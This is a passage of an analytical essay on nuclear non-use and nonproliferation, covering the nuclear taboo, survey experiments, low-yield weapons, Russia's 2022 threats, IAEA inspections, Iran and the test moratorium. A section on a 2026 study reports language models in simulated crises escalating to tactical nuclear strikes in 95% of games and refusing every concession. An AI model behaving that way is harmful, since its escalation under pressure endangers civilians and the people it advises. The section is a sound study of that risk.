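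The long record of non-use is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is compatible with a strong norm, with reliable deterrence, and with a good deal of luck. If the chance of nuclear use had been 1% every year since 1945, there would still have been a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without it. The risk was far higher in some years. President Kennedy guessed that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war (Bunn, 2026, *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*).

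### What the public would approve

If leaders hold back because they fear public opinion, the public should object to nuclear use. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in a 2013 survey experiment. A sample of Americans read a story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in Syria, then chose whether to destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons. The stated chances of success varied between respondents. About a fifth preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to succeed. When the nuclear strike had a 90% chance and the conventional one 45%, about half did. Press and colleagues concluded that most people judged the options by their results and that norms constrained them only weakly.

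In 2017 Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran. The president could continue a ground invasion, in which about 20,000 American soldiers would die, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear weapon on a city. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when they expected it to kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% when they expected it to kill two million. In both versions, nearly 60% said they would approve if the president used it. In later surveys by Sagan, Valentino and Janina Dill, the British, French and Israeli publics also supported nuclear strikes that worked better than conventional ones, though support fell as civilian deaths rose. Other things being equal, people preferred conventional weapons, so they had some aversion to nuclear ones.

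Carpenter and Montgomery reran the Iran experiment in 2020 and reached a different conclusion. They added questions about respondents' knowledge of international law, varied how they framed the choice, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly affected what Americans would support. In other experiments, support for nuclear use fell when researchers told people more about its disadvantages. These results suggest that norms limit public support more than the original experiment implied, but the norm measured in the 2020 study protects civilians. It would offer less protection against a nuclear strike on ships at sea or troops in a desert.

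Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco came closer to testing the nuclear taboo itself. They found that Russian respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area. Because the blast would put hardly anyone at risk, concern for civilians cannot easily explain this result, though fear of what might follow still could.

These surveys are weak evidence of what a president would do. Respondents have a few minutes, accept the odds that the researcher gives them and bear no responsibility for the result. A president has to worry that the weapon might fail, that the war might spread and that later generations might condemn him. He may also misjudge the public. If Eisenhower believed that voters would be horrified, the belief restrained him whether or not it was true, so surveys showing public approval cannot refute Tannenwald's account of his decision. They do suggest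 that a leader who ordered a successful strike might lose less political support at home than the taboo implies.

There is less evidence about officials. Reid Pauly studied American war games from 1958 to 1972, in which officials and experts played the leaders of states in a crisis. Goddard and Larkin report that he found players worried about both retaliation and a reputation as warmongers. The players faced no real risk of either, but they had far more relevant experience than the general public.

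### Smaller and more accurate weapons

Goddard and Larkin think the debate has been too crude. Scholars have tried to find out whether "rationalist" explanations, based on consequences, are stronger than "normative" ones, based on what is appropriate. But each label covers mechanisms that can push in opposite directions.

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. The American Minuteman III missile carries a 300-kiloton warhead, and half of its warheads would land within about 120 to 200 metres of the target. The newer B61-12 bomb can be set to as little as 0.3 kilotons, a fiftieth of the Hiroshima yield, and may land within five metres. Goddard and Larkin cite a calculation that an attack on China's missile silos would kill three to four million people with Minuteman IIIs, but might kill as few as 700 with accurate low-yield weapons.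 The calculation assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which reduces fallout. They also stress that any nuclear weapon used on a city would kill a great many people.

Such weapons should affect the chance of nuclear use differently, depending on what has prevented it so far:

| What has prevented nuclear use | Likely effect of accurate, low-yield weapons |
|---|---|
| Fear of unbearable damage in return | Use becomes more likely, since a small strike may provoke little or no retaliation |
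| Belief that the other side would really carry out its threat | Use becomes less likely, since a threat of limited retaliation is easier to believe |
| A taboo on all nuclear weapons | Little changes |
| Concern for civilians | Use becomes more likely, since fewer civilians would die |

Military planners have justified building small nuclear weapons by arguing that if Russia used one, an American president with only large ones might have to choose between giving in and starting a general war. Russian leaders might then count on him to give in. This argument is limited because a state might fire first if it feared that an accurate attack could destroy its entire arsenal.

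William Perry, a former American defence secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilisation. General James Cartwright, who had commanded America's nuclear forces, said the same year that greater precision could make the weapons more usable.

Moral arguments against nuclear weapons can also be used to justify more precise weapons. The campaigners behind the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states supported in 2017, call nuclear weapons inhumane and indiscriminate. That strengthens the stigma against today's arsenals, but it invites the reply that a more discriminating weapon would be acceptable. When American Catholic bishops condemned deterrence in the 1980s for relying on mass slaughter, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter answered that there were moral grounds for building more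 precise weapons. Goddard and Larkin warn that the important moral distinction could become the one between precise and imprecise weapons, rather than the one between nuclear and conventional weapons.

They do not predict which argument will win, but their analysis gives a practical reason to defend a simple rule against all nuclear use. Everyone can tell whether a nuclear weapon has exploded, whereas officials can dispute whether a strike was precise enough.

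### Russia in the autumn of 2022

The most serious recent test came during Russia's war against Ukraine. In September 2022 Ukrainian forces routed the Russian army around Kharkiv. On 21 September Vladimir Putin announced a mobilisation and said he would use every available means if anyone threatened Russia's territorial integrity, adding that he was not bluffing. Nine days later he annexed four Ukrainian regions. *Competition in Risk Taking* (Ethik und Militär, 2022) explains that the annexation let him present the war as a defence of Russian soil.

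*What We Know And What We Don't Know About The Fall Crisis* (Kühn, 2026) reports that American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use at "fifty percent or higher". Accounts differ on what the estimate depended on. Bunn ties it to a Ukrainian advance that threatened Crimea. National Security Desk, drawing on the journalist Bob Woodward's book *War*, ties it to the encirclement of about 30,000 Russian troops against the Dnipro river at Kherson. In both accounts, it was an estimate of what Putin would do if Russia's military position got worse. For example, if the chance of encirclement was 40% and the chance of nuclear use after it was 50%, the chance of a nuclear strike by that route was 20%.

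American agencies learned that senior Russian officers had discussed when and how they might use a tactical, or battlefield, nuclear weapon. Putin did not take part in the intercepted conversations. American officials disagreed about whether the officers were serious or doing routine planning, and nearly all the public evidence comes from those officials.

On 21 October 2022 the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told his Russian counterpart that any nuclear use would lead the United States to reconsider all the limits it had observed in Ukraine, and would isolate Russia. India's defence minister also warned Russia against it. On 27 October Putin said publicly that a nuclear strike made no political or military sense. China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke against nuclear use in early November. On 9 November Russia announced its withdrawal from the west bank at Kherson, and its troops crossed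 the river over the next few nights. The encirclement that American officials had feared never happened, so it is not known whether Putin would have responded to one with a nuclear strike.

National Security Desk argues that military and political drawbacks, rather than a taboo, kept Putin from using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Ukrainian troops were too spread out to make a good target, the explosion would have been on land that Russia had just claimed, and NATO might have entered the war. Russia also risked losing trade with China and India, on which it depended. National Security Desk takes the fact that Russian generals met to discuss using nuclear weapons as evidence that they did not find it unthinkable.

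The officers' discussions count against a taboo in Müller's strict sense, at least within the general staff. They are weaker evidence against a norm of any kind, because armies plan for many things that their governments never intend to do. The consequences on the list may also come partly from a norm. China and India had no forces at risk in Ukraine. If they would have turned against Russia because they thought nuclear use illegitimate, then the norm restrained Putin by giving him more to lose, even if he felt no scruples. But they may have objected out of self-interest, since a nuclear war would have damaged their economies and encouraged their own rivals.

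Experts have not settled why nuclear weapons have gone unused. *The Fall Crisis of 2022* (Kühn, 2025) reviews the main theories of non-use and concludes that, without verifiable evidence, all of them can explain that crisis to some degree. *Nuclear Deterrence After Ukraine Review* (Chyba, 2025) adds that even the deterrent effect is hard to break down. Russia may have feared nuclear weapons, or simply a war with a much stronger alliance, and such a war could easily have turned nuclear.

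Chyba also reports Tannenwald's view that the taboo has held in its most basic sense, because nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon. The taboo did not stop Russia from using its arsenal to frighten others. By one count, senior Russian officials made 135 statements about nuclear weapons between February 2022 and December 2024. A norm against use can survive repeated threats, although each threat presents nuclear use as a real option.

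### Norms after New START

While Russia was making these threats, the treaties that limited its arsenal were ending. New START, the last agreement to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation during the war. Shortly before the treaty expired, Chyba warned that the United States, Russia and China might each decide to match the other two combined. That would guarantee an endless arms race, because all three can meet that target only if none of them has any weapons.

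Woolf (2026), in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*, argues that nuclear restraint must now depend more on norms. She points out that the nuclear order has always rested on unwritten understandings as well as treaties, above all the understanding that nuclear weapons are for the most extreme circumstances. These understandings developed in the 1950s and 1960s, before the main arms-control agreements, when people remembered Hiroshima and could see governments testing bombs in the open air. As a start, she wants the nuclear powers to reissue earlier statements about the dangers of unrestrained competition and to reaffirm that they will cooperate to reduce the risks.

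Her history offers some support for this. The two sides made deep cuts in deployed warheads only as relations improved, when both had decided they could be secure with fewer weapons. That fits Downs and colleagues' argument that arms-control treaties often recorded what states were willing to do anyway. If so, the end of a treaty may matter less than a decline in states' willingness to limit their weapons.

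But a government can easily make a statement and later disregard it. In January 2022 the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Russia, jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month and began threatening to use its nuclear weapons. Repeating a declaration might still make breaking it more politically damaging, as the Chinese and Indian warnings may have done in 2022, but it gives a government little reason to trust a rival that has already ignored one.

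A more specific norm would be easier to check. Tannenwald (2020) suggested that if arms-control treaties lapsed, the nuclear powers could observe a rule of "no new deployments" beyond New START's limits. But a norm can replace a treaty's promises more easily than its verification. Satellites can count silos, bombers and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, which is one reason New START provided for inspectors.

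### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have also begun to look for the taboo in artificial intelligence. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three large language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's action, announced an intended action of their own and then chose what to do, which could differ from the announcement. Their thirty options ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

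At least one side escalated to tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. The models mostly discussed nuclear weapons as instruments, with no sign of horror. They were much more reluctant to begin an all-out nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose to do so once. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, but only because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen action more extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

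GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use in only one of its six open-ended games, but in all eight with a deadline. Even then, it tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Payne suggests that its training had given it a restraint that pressure could overcome.

The rules of the game may explain much of this. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with a big enough lead won outright. Civilian deaths did not count in the score. Threats against cities had their full effect only after one side had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a reason to use one. In one scenario, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that they must consider every option despite the nuclear taboo. The 95% may also include games in which a model threatened cities without striking anything, because the scale ranks that threat above a limited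 strike. No human players faced the same scenarios for comparison.

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He suggests that models may lack the fear that helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that the human taboo may be more fragile than it looks because it has so rarely been tested. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right. It shows that a system can learn from human writing that people regard nuclear weapons as special, and still use them when the rules reward it. Governments that want such systems to advise them in a crisis therefore have reason to test them under pressure as well as in calm conditions.

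### Telling a taboo from prudence

The clearest evidence of an internalised norm would come from a leader who had a safe and useful nuclear option and refused it. The target might be a desert bunker too deep for conventional weapons to destroy, with no civilians nearby and no enemy ally able to retaliate. If the leader accepted heavy losses among his own soldiers rather than use a nuclear weapon, prudence about the immediate war would not explain the choice. The wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf come close to this case, but in each of them officials also doubted that nuclear weapons would work or worried about a wider war.

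A leader's reasons for not using nuclear weapons would still matter. Under a taboo, we would expect him to dismiss the idea before anyone studied it. Under the tradition of non-use that Paul describes, he would hear the case and then worry about precedent and reputation. Under simple prudence, he would ask about fallout, targets and retaliation, and his decision would depend on the answers. Memoirs are poor evidence of these reasons because former leaders like to appear humane. Recordings and minutes made at the time are better, and the most important ones for 2022 are in Moscow.

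Accurate low-yield weapons provide another test of why leaders have held back. If governments acquire them and their leaders remain as reluctant as before, fear of mass destruction cannot have been the main restraint. If they start to plan limited strikes and describe them as humane, then concern for civilians probably accounted for much of the restraint that Tannenwald attributes to the taboo.

The reaction to a first use since 1945 would be the most revealing evidence of whether non-use depends on a taboo or on an unbroken precedent. If there is a taboo, distant states with nothing to gain would punish the user even if this harmed their own interests, and other nuclear powers would go on holding back even where they could safely use nuclear weapons too. If non-use depends on precedent, one successful strike could make the next one easier.

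## What has kept most states from acquiring nuclear weapons

The more states have nuclear weapons, the more leaders must refrain from using them. In March 1963 President Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. There were four at the time: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since joined them, making nine. Scholars count about thirty states that have looked seriously into building a bomb, so most of them stopped.

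The difference between Kennedy's figures and the nine states that now have nuclear weapons doesn't show how well any policy worked. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. Such estimates rested largely on which countries would be able to build a bomb, and some of those countries may never have wanted one.

Enforcement is more likely to work against nuclear weapons than against most dangerous technologies. Making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb takes reactors, chemical plants or halls full of centrifuges, which are expensive and hard to hide. If states have held back mainly for reasons other than enforcement, inspections are unlikely to be enough for technologies that are easier to conceal.

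### What the treaty requires and how inspectors check it

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Under the treaty, the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may not help anyone else to get nuclear weapons, and they promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty confirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

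*The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order*, from the Indian defence institute IDSA, puts the number of ratifications of the Non-Proliferation Treaty at 191. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and India called the treaty "nuclear apartheid". The complaint has some merit, because the five recognised nuclear powers still have their weapons and China and France are adding to theirs. If Tyler was right that people obey rules they consider fair, this inequality makes other states less likely to comply with the treaty.

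The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, carries out the inspections. For a state without nuclear weapons, they work roughly as follows:

1. The state declares all its nuclear material and facilities, gives the agency their designs and keeps accounts of every kilogram that moves.
2. Inspectors visit, compare the accounts with what they find, and weigh and sample the material.
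3. Seals and cameras show whether anybody has moved material between visits.
4. Each year the agency decides whether it can conclude that none of the declared material has gone missing.

In 2025 inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, visited over 1,400 facilities and drew conclusions for 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

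The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect missing nuclear material before a state could turn it into a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, its threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and it aims to check such material every month. Iran's uranium is enriched to 60%, so 42 kilograms of it contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which the agency treats as enough for one bomb after further enrichment.

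Enriching uranium from 60% uranium-235 to the 90% that weapon designers prefer takes little extra work. About 7 of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium are uranium-235. Leaving losses aside, an enrichment plant has to remove about 988 of the other 993 to reach 60%, and only about 4 more to reach 90%.

Inspectors are much better at checking declared nuclear activities than at finding hidden ones. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, parts of it at a site they had regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that lets inspectors visit more places and take environmental samples, since even a speck of enriched uranium on a wall can reveal undeclared work.

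### What happens after a breach

When the agency finds a problem that the state will not resolve, its director general reports to a board of 35 member states. The board can declare the state in non-compliance and refer it to the United Nations Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto either measure, and the treaty allows these same five states to keep nuclear weapons. The treaty sets no penalties. A state can leave the treaty on three months' notice by declaring that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

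North Korea advanced towards a bomb while it belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It joined in 1985 and let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency seven years later. Their samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. A 1994 agreement with the United States froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused it of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

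So verification had worked more than a decade before the first test, but nobody had an acceptable way to act on what it found. North Korean artillery could bombard Seoul, which made attacking the North very dangerous, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the first test and tightened them repeatedly, but North Korea carried out five more tests. In the decision model, p was close to 1 and F was high, but a government that thought its survival depended on the bomb put G even higher.

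### States that did not want the bomb

Most governments, unlike North Korea's, have never come close to a confrontation over nuclear weapons. In *Nonproliferation Norms* (2009), the political scientist Maria Rost Rublee argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty changed what governments wanted as well as what they feared. In the 1950s, the bomb was seen as a sign of a modern power. After most states had promised to do without it, starting a weapons programme made a country look like an outlaw.

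Rublee distinguishes three ways in which this could restrain a government. Its leaders may be persuaded that nuclear weapons would make the country less safe or less worthy. They may conform without changing their minds, to gain approval or avoid censure. Or they may identify with respected states and copy them. Only persuasion clearly produces an internalised norm, while conformity comes from the fear of losing standing, R in the model. Her cases included Japan, Egypt, Libya, Germany and Sweden. Egypt supports her argument because it ratified the treaty in 1981 even though it had a nuclear-armed rival next door and no ally's nuclear protection. But it had also begun to receive large amounts of American aid, which building a bomb would have put at risk.

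Sweden had a much better chance of succeeding. It had its own uranium and capable engineers, its neutrality left it without formal allies, and in 1954 its supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons. The governing Social Democrats were divided. Their women's organisation campaigned against the bomb, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander kept postponing the decision while research continued. The public, at first fairly evenly split, turned strongly against the bomb, and Sweden signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

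Sweden seems to have argued its way to a norm against nuclear weapons, but other factors pushed it in the same direction. Officers realised that a bomb would use up money they wanted for aircraft. The United States offered reactor fuel on condition that Sweden used it peacefully, and some Swedish planners expected American help in a war despite their country's neutrality. Postponing the decision also gave opponents a decade to win an argument they might have lost in 1954.

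Jacques Hymans, in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), gives norms less credit. He thinks the consequences of getting the bomb are so uncertain that few leaders want it, with or without a treaty. Those who do tend to be what he calls oppositional nationalists, who see their country as in conflict with a hostile outsider and at least that outsider's equal. They want the bomb out of fear, and are proud enough to believe they can get it and manage the consequences.

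Hymans measured these attitudes by coding leaders' speeches in France, Australia, Argentina and India. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974 but did not test again until May 1998, two months after Atal Bihari Vajpayee came to power. Hymans counts Vajpayee as an oppositional nationalist. Argentina's military rulers rejected the treaty as unfair and built a secret enrichment plant, but Hymans found no sign that they were trying to make a bomb.

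If he is right, much of the world's nuclear restraint did not depend on a norm. A leader who has never wanted a bomb would refrain even if M were zero. That restraint could also end if an election or a coup replaced him. However, four countries are a small sample, and knowing which leaders sought the bomb may bias how a researcher reads their speeches.

### Threats that worked before anyone carried them out

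American sanctions have a poor record of stopping nuclear programmes. Pakistan and North Korea both built bombs despite them. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argued that this record is misleading because the threat of sanctions mainly deters states from starting a programme.

Suppose twenty governments are tempted to build a bomb and the threat of US sanctions deters sixteen of them. The other four start building and continue after the sanctions are imposed. Anyone who studied only the imposed sanctions would count four failures and no successes, though the policy had worked in sixteen cases. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made a similar point about treaties, where the cases we observe are those that governments selected.

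Miller dates the credible threat of American sanctions to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries trading in the most sensitive nuclear technology. Using data on countries from 1950 to 2000, he found that the states most dependent on the United States then became less likely to start weapons programmes. The countries that still started programmes were isolated and had little to lose from sanctions. He also examined South Korea and Taiwan, which had begun programmes earlier and stopped under American pressure.

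South Korea's nuclear weapons programme followed the withdrawal of an American division in 1971. When the country tried to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, American officials warned that the purchase would endanger its whole relationship with the United States, and South Korea cancelled it in 1976. The episode is hard to attribute to either sanctions or alliances alone, because American protection removed much of the reason for a bomb and losing that protection was the threatened penalty for pursuing one.

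Miller doesn't treat sanctions and norms as strict alternatives, since countries that depend on the United States are also more likely to care about the norms it promotes. His statistics therefore can't fully separate governments that feared losing American trade from those that wanted to remain respectable. But they make it hard to attribute the record of restraint to conscience alone, because a purely internal restraint should have worked about as well in states that had little to do with the United States.

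A rough test of the alliance explanation is now under way. According to the IDSA analysis, American protection was among the main reasons allies in Europe and Asia did without their own nuclear weapons, and President Trump's remarks have damaged the credibility of that protection. In March 2025 he said he would not defend NATO members that did not pay. A year later France arranged for partners including Germany, Poland and Sweden to host French aircraft on nuclear missions. There is solid public support in South Korea for building a bomb, and some influential Japanese want to review their country's refusal to have one. If Japan and South Korea lost confidence in American protection and still refused to build a bomb, that would be much stronger evidence for Rublee's argument than their record so far.

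South Africa went further than Sweden and is the only state to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. Its white minority government was already isolated over apartheid when it built six bombs, which fits Miller's argument. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989, and South Africa dismantled the bombs, joined the NPT in 1991 and revealed what it had done in 1993. Inspectors read the production records, went wherever they asked to go and found nothing that contradicted the account.

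De Klerk's reasons for dismantling South Africa's nuclear weapons were mostly practical. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Soviet Union was in decline, and the bomb was an obstacle to restoring normal trade and diplomacy. Many people suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress. Revulsion at the weapon seems to have played little part. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave South Africa a recognised way to show that it had changed, and other governments rewarded it for doing so.

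### Bombing a nuclear programme

Military force can destroy a nuclear facility even if its owner doesn't care about sanctions or international reputation. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was about to start operating. The attack is often cited as proof that bombing can stop a state from acquiring nuclear weapons, because Iraq never acquired one.

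Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), which uses Iraqi sources and interviews with scientists, found that Iraq was drifting towards the ability to make a bomb before Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, but had no organised programme to do it. The reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and the IAEA would have watched it. After the raid, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret programme and gave it far more people and money. It turned to enriching uranium, which took longer but was easier to hide, and by 1991 Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon.

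In her account, the attack both delayed Iraq and made it more determined. Nobody can know whether Saddam would have ordered a bomb anyway during his long war with Iran. Defeat in 1991, followed by years of inspections that Iraq had to accept under sanctions, finally ended the programme. Bombing does not always provoke a bigger effort. Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have tried again.

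### Iran before and after the strikes

Iran has faced almost every kind of enforcement. In 2015 it agreed with six powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, keep only a small stock and accept unusually close monitoring, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was within the limits. A penalty deters a state only if the state can avoid it by complying, and Iran had now been penalised while complying. It began to exceed the limits in 2019 and was enriching to 60% by 2021.

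On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear facilities on 22 June. AP (2025) reported from a confidential IAEA document that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% when the war began. That would be enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The attacks appear to have destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, but the agency and Western governments think most of the 60% uranium survived, according to Newsmax's *IAEA Report* (2026).

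Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025 and resumed some of it in September, after an agreement in Cairo. Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reports that by February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except an unfinished power station. Iran never admitted them to the bombed sites. It also did not deliver the special report, required by its inspection agreement after an attack, that would have shown where the uranium was. European governments had by then restored United Nations sanctions, and Iran had declared the Cairo agreement over in November 2025.

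The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's November report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, describes a brief chance of a settlement. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum under which Iran would dilute its enriched uranium while inspectors watched. Trump declared it over three weeks later. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years, with Russia and China voting against.

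Since the second war began, inspectors have had access only to the Bushehr power station, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5%. They see the rest of the programme through commercial satellite images. Before the 2026 war, these showed vehicles coming and going at the tunnels in Isfahan where Iran had stored its uranium enriched to 60%, but not what the vehicles carried. The agency does not know how much of that uranium remains or where it is. It also cannot say exactly where Iran was setting up a fourth enrichment plant. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), inspectors were due to visit that plant on the day the strikes began in June 2025.

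Nobody outside Iran can rule out that it has diverted uranium to a weapon, although none of this proves that it has. Inspectors should check the material every month, but they have not done so for about seventeen months. *Nuclear disarmament, arms control, non-proliferation and security*, from the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, concludes that the 2025 attacks undermined their stated purpose by ending continuous monitoring. Iran now refuses to discuss inspections while Trump threatens more strikes. It has also asked the agency to keep its information from being "misused or exploited". A state that expects to be bombed has reason to fear that a list of its facilities will be used to choose targets.

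Force has reduced what Iran can do for now. In October 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said he had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Supporters of the strikes can fairly reply to SIPRI that monitoring had not stopped Iran from enriching uranium to 60%.

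It is harder to establish whether the attacks made Iran want a bomb more. Members of parliament proposed leaving the NPT in the spring of 2026 and again after the September referral. One of them complained that the treaty had not protected Iran from nuclear-armed attackers, but said that the policy against building weapons was unchanged, according to Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*. The secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council also said the policy was unchanged but kept withdrawal open as an option, according to *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet linked to Hezbollah. These statements don't settle the question, because threatening to leave may be a way to bargain and a government planning a secret bomb would make the same denials.

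The attacks on Iran raise the expected penalty for pursuing a nuclear weapon, but they also raise G, because a leader whose country was bombed twice while it had no nuclear weapons can see that nobody has bombed North Korea, which has them. The attacks may also have lowered M. Khamenei had issued a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Critics doubted its sincerity and pointed out that he could reverse it, but if it did restrain the programme, the attackers killed the man whose authority stood behind it. The available evidence suggests that Iran is further from a bomb than it was in June 2025, but has more reason to want one and is much harder to monitor.

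### The moratorium on nuclear tests

Nuclear testing is a useful comparison because the world can monitor the limit but has no legal means to enforce it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits every nuclear explosion, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. Eight have not, including the United States and China, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, testing has nearly stopped, after more than 2,000 explosions since 1945. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, the United States in 1992 and China in 1996. India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and only North Korea has tested openly since then.

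Some states gave up little by not testing. The United States had carried out over 1,000 tests and could maintain its weapons with computer models and laboratory experiments, so a ban helped to preserve its lead. India and Pakistan have had more to learn from further tests but have not tested for 28 years, although neither has signed the test-ban treaty. Fear of sanctions and of each other's response could explain their restraint just as well as a belief that testing is wrong.

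A worldwide network of about 300 stations monitors for nuclear explosions, and it detected all six North Korean tests. Small explosions are harder to detect, especially if a state muffles them by decoupling, which means setting off the device in a large underground cavity so that less of the shock reaches the surrounding rock. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, but only after it enters into force.

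In October 2025 Trump ordered the "Department of War" to test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that this department doesn't test nuclear weapons, and that it was unclear whether he meant explosions or missile flights. In February 2026 American officials accused China of a muffled test on 22 June 2020. One official, Christopher Yeaw, said that the United States would match what China and Russia were doing, but not with huge explosions in the atmosphere. China called the accusation "outright lies".

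The head of the test-ban organisation said his network had found nothing consistent with a nuclear test that day. He added that it can detect only explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb (Tandon, AFP, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). American officials put China's tests in the hundreds of tonnes, so the alleged explosion may have been too small for the network to identify. In March 2026 the State Department had still not decided how to carry out Trump's order and did not rule out full underground explosions, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*.

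China, Russia and the United States still treat nuclear testing as something that needs an excuse. China and Russia deny testing, and American officials say any American tests would be a response to cheating. By Finnemore and Sikkink's reasoning, such justifications show that a norm against testing exists. They also show how the norm could end, because a government that believes its rivals are testing in secret will see little point in abstaining, even if it is wrong.

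Better verification would therefore protect this norm even without penalties. The United States has blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how to recognise a decoupled test (Trevithick, *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, 2026). In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), Daryl Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their former test sites before the treaty enters into force. Such checks could settle future accusations, but they would probably come too late to establish what happened in China in 2020.

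## The ban on biological weapons and its lack of inspections

The treaty that bans biological weapons provides no inspectors, and a weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary laboratory. Violations are therefore harder to detect than nuclear tests, most of which monitoring stations can detect even though nobody has the legal power to stop them. Because a cheat is so unlikely to be caught, the ban's history is a good test of whether a norm can hold against secret cheating.

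### Why the United States gave up its biological weapons

By 1969 the United States had spent more than 25 years developing biological weapons and kept a stockpile of them in Arkansas. On 25 November that year, President Richard Nixon renounced them without asking the Soviet Union for anything in return. He ordered the armed forces to destroy the stockpile and do only defensive research, and in February 1970 he extended the order to toxins (poisons that living things produce).

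Nixon had mixed reasons for renouncing biological weapons. In public he warned that they could cause global epidemics and harm future generations. In private, his speechwriter William Safire recalled, he said, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Many Americans were already angry about chemical warfare, because the army was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and one of its nerve-agent tests had apparently killed thousands of sheep in Utah. Renouncing biological weapons let Nixon respond to this anger while keeping the tear gas and herbicides.

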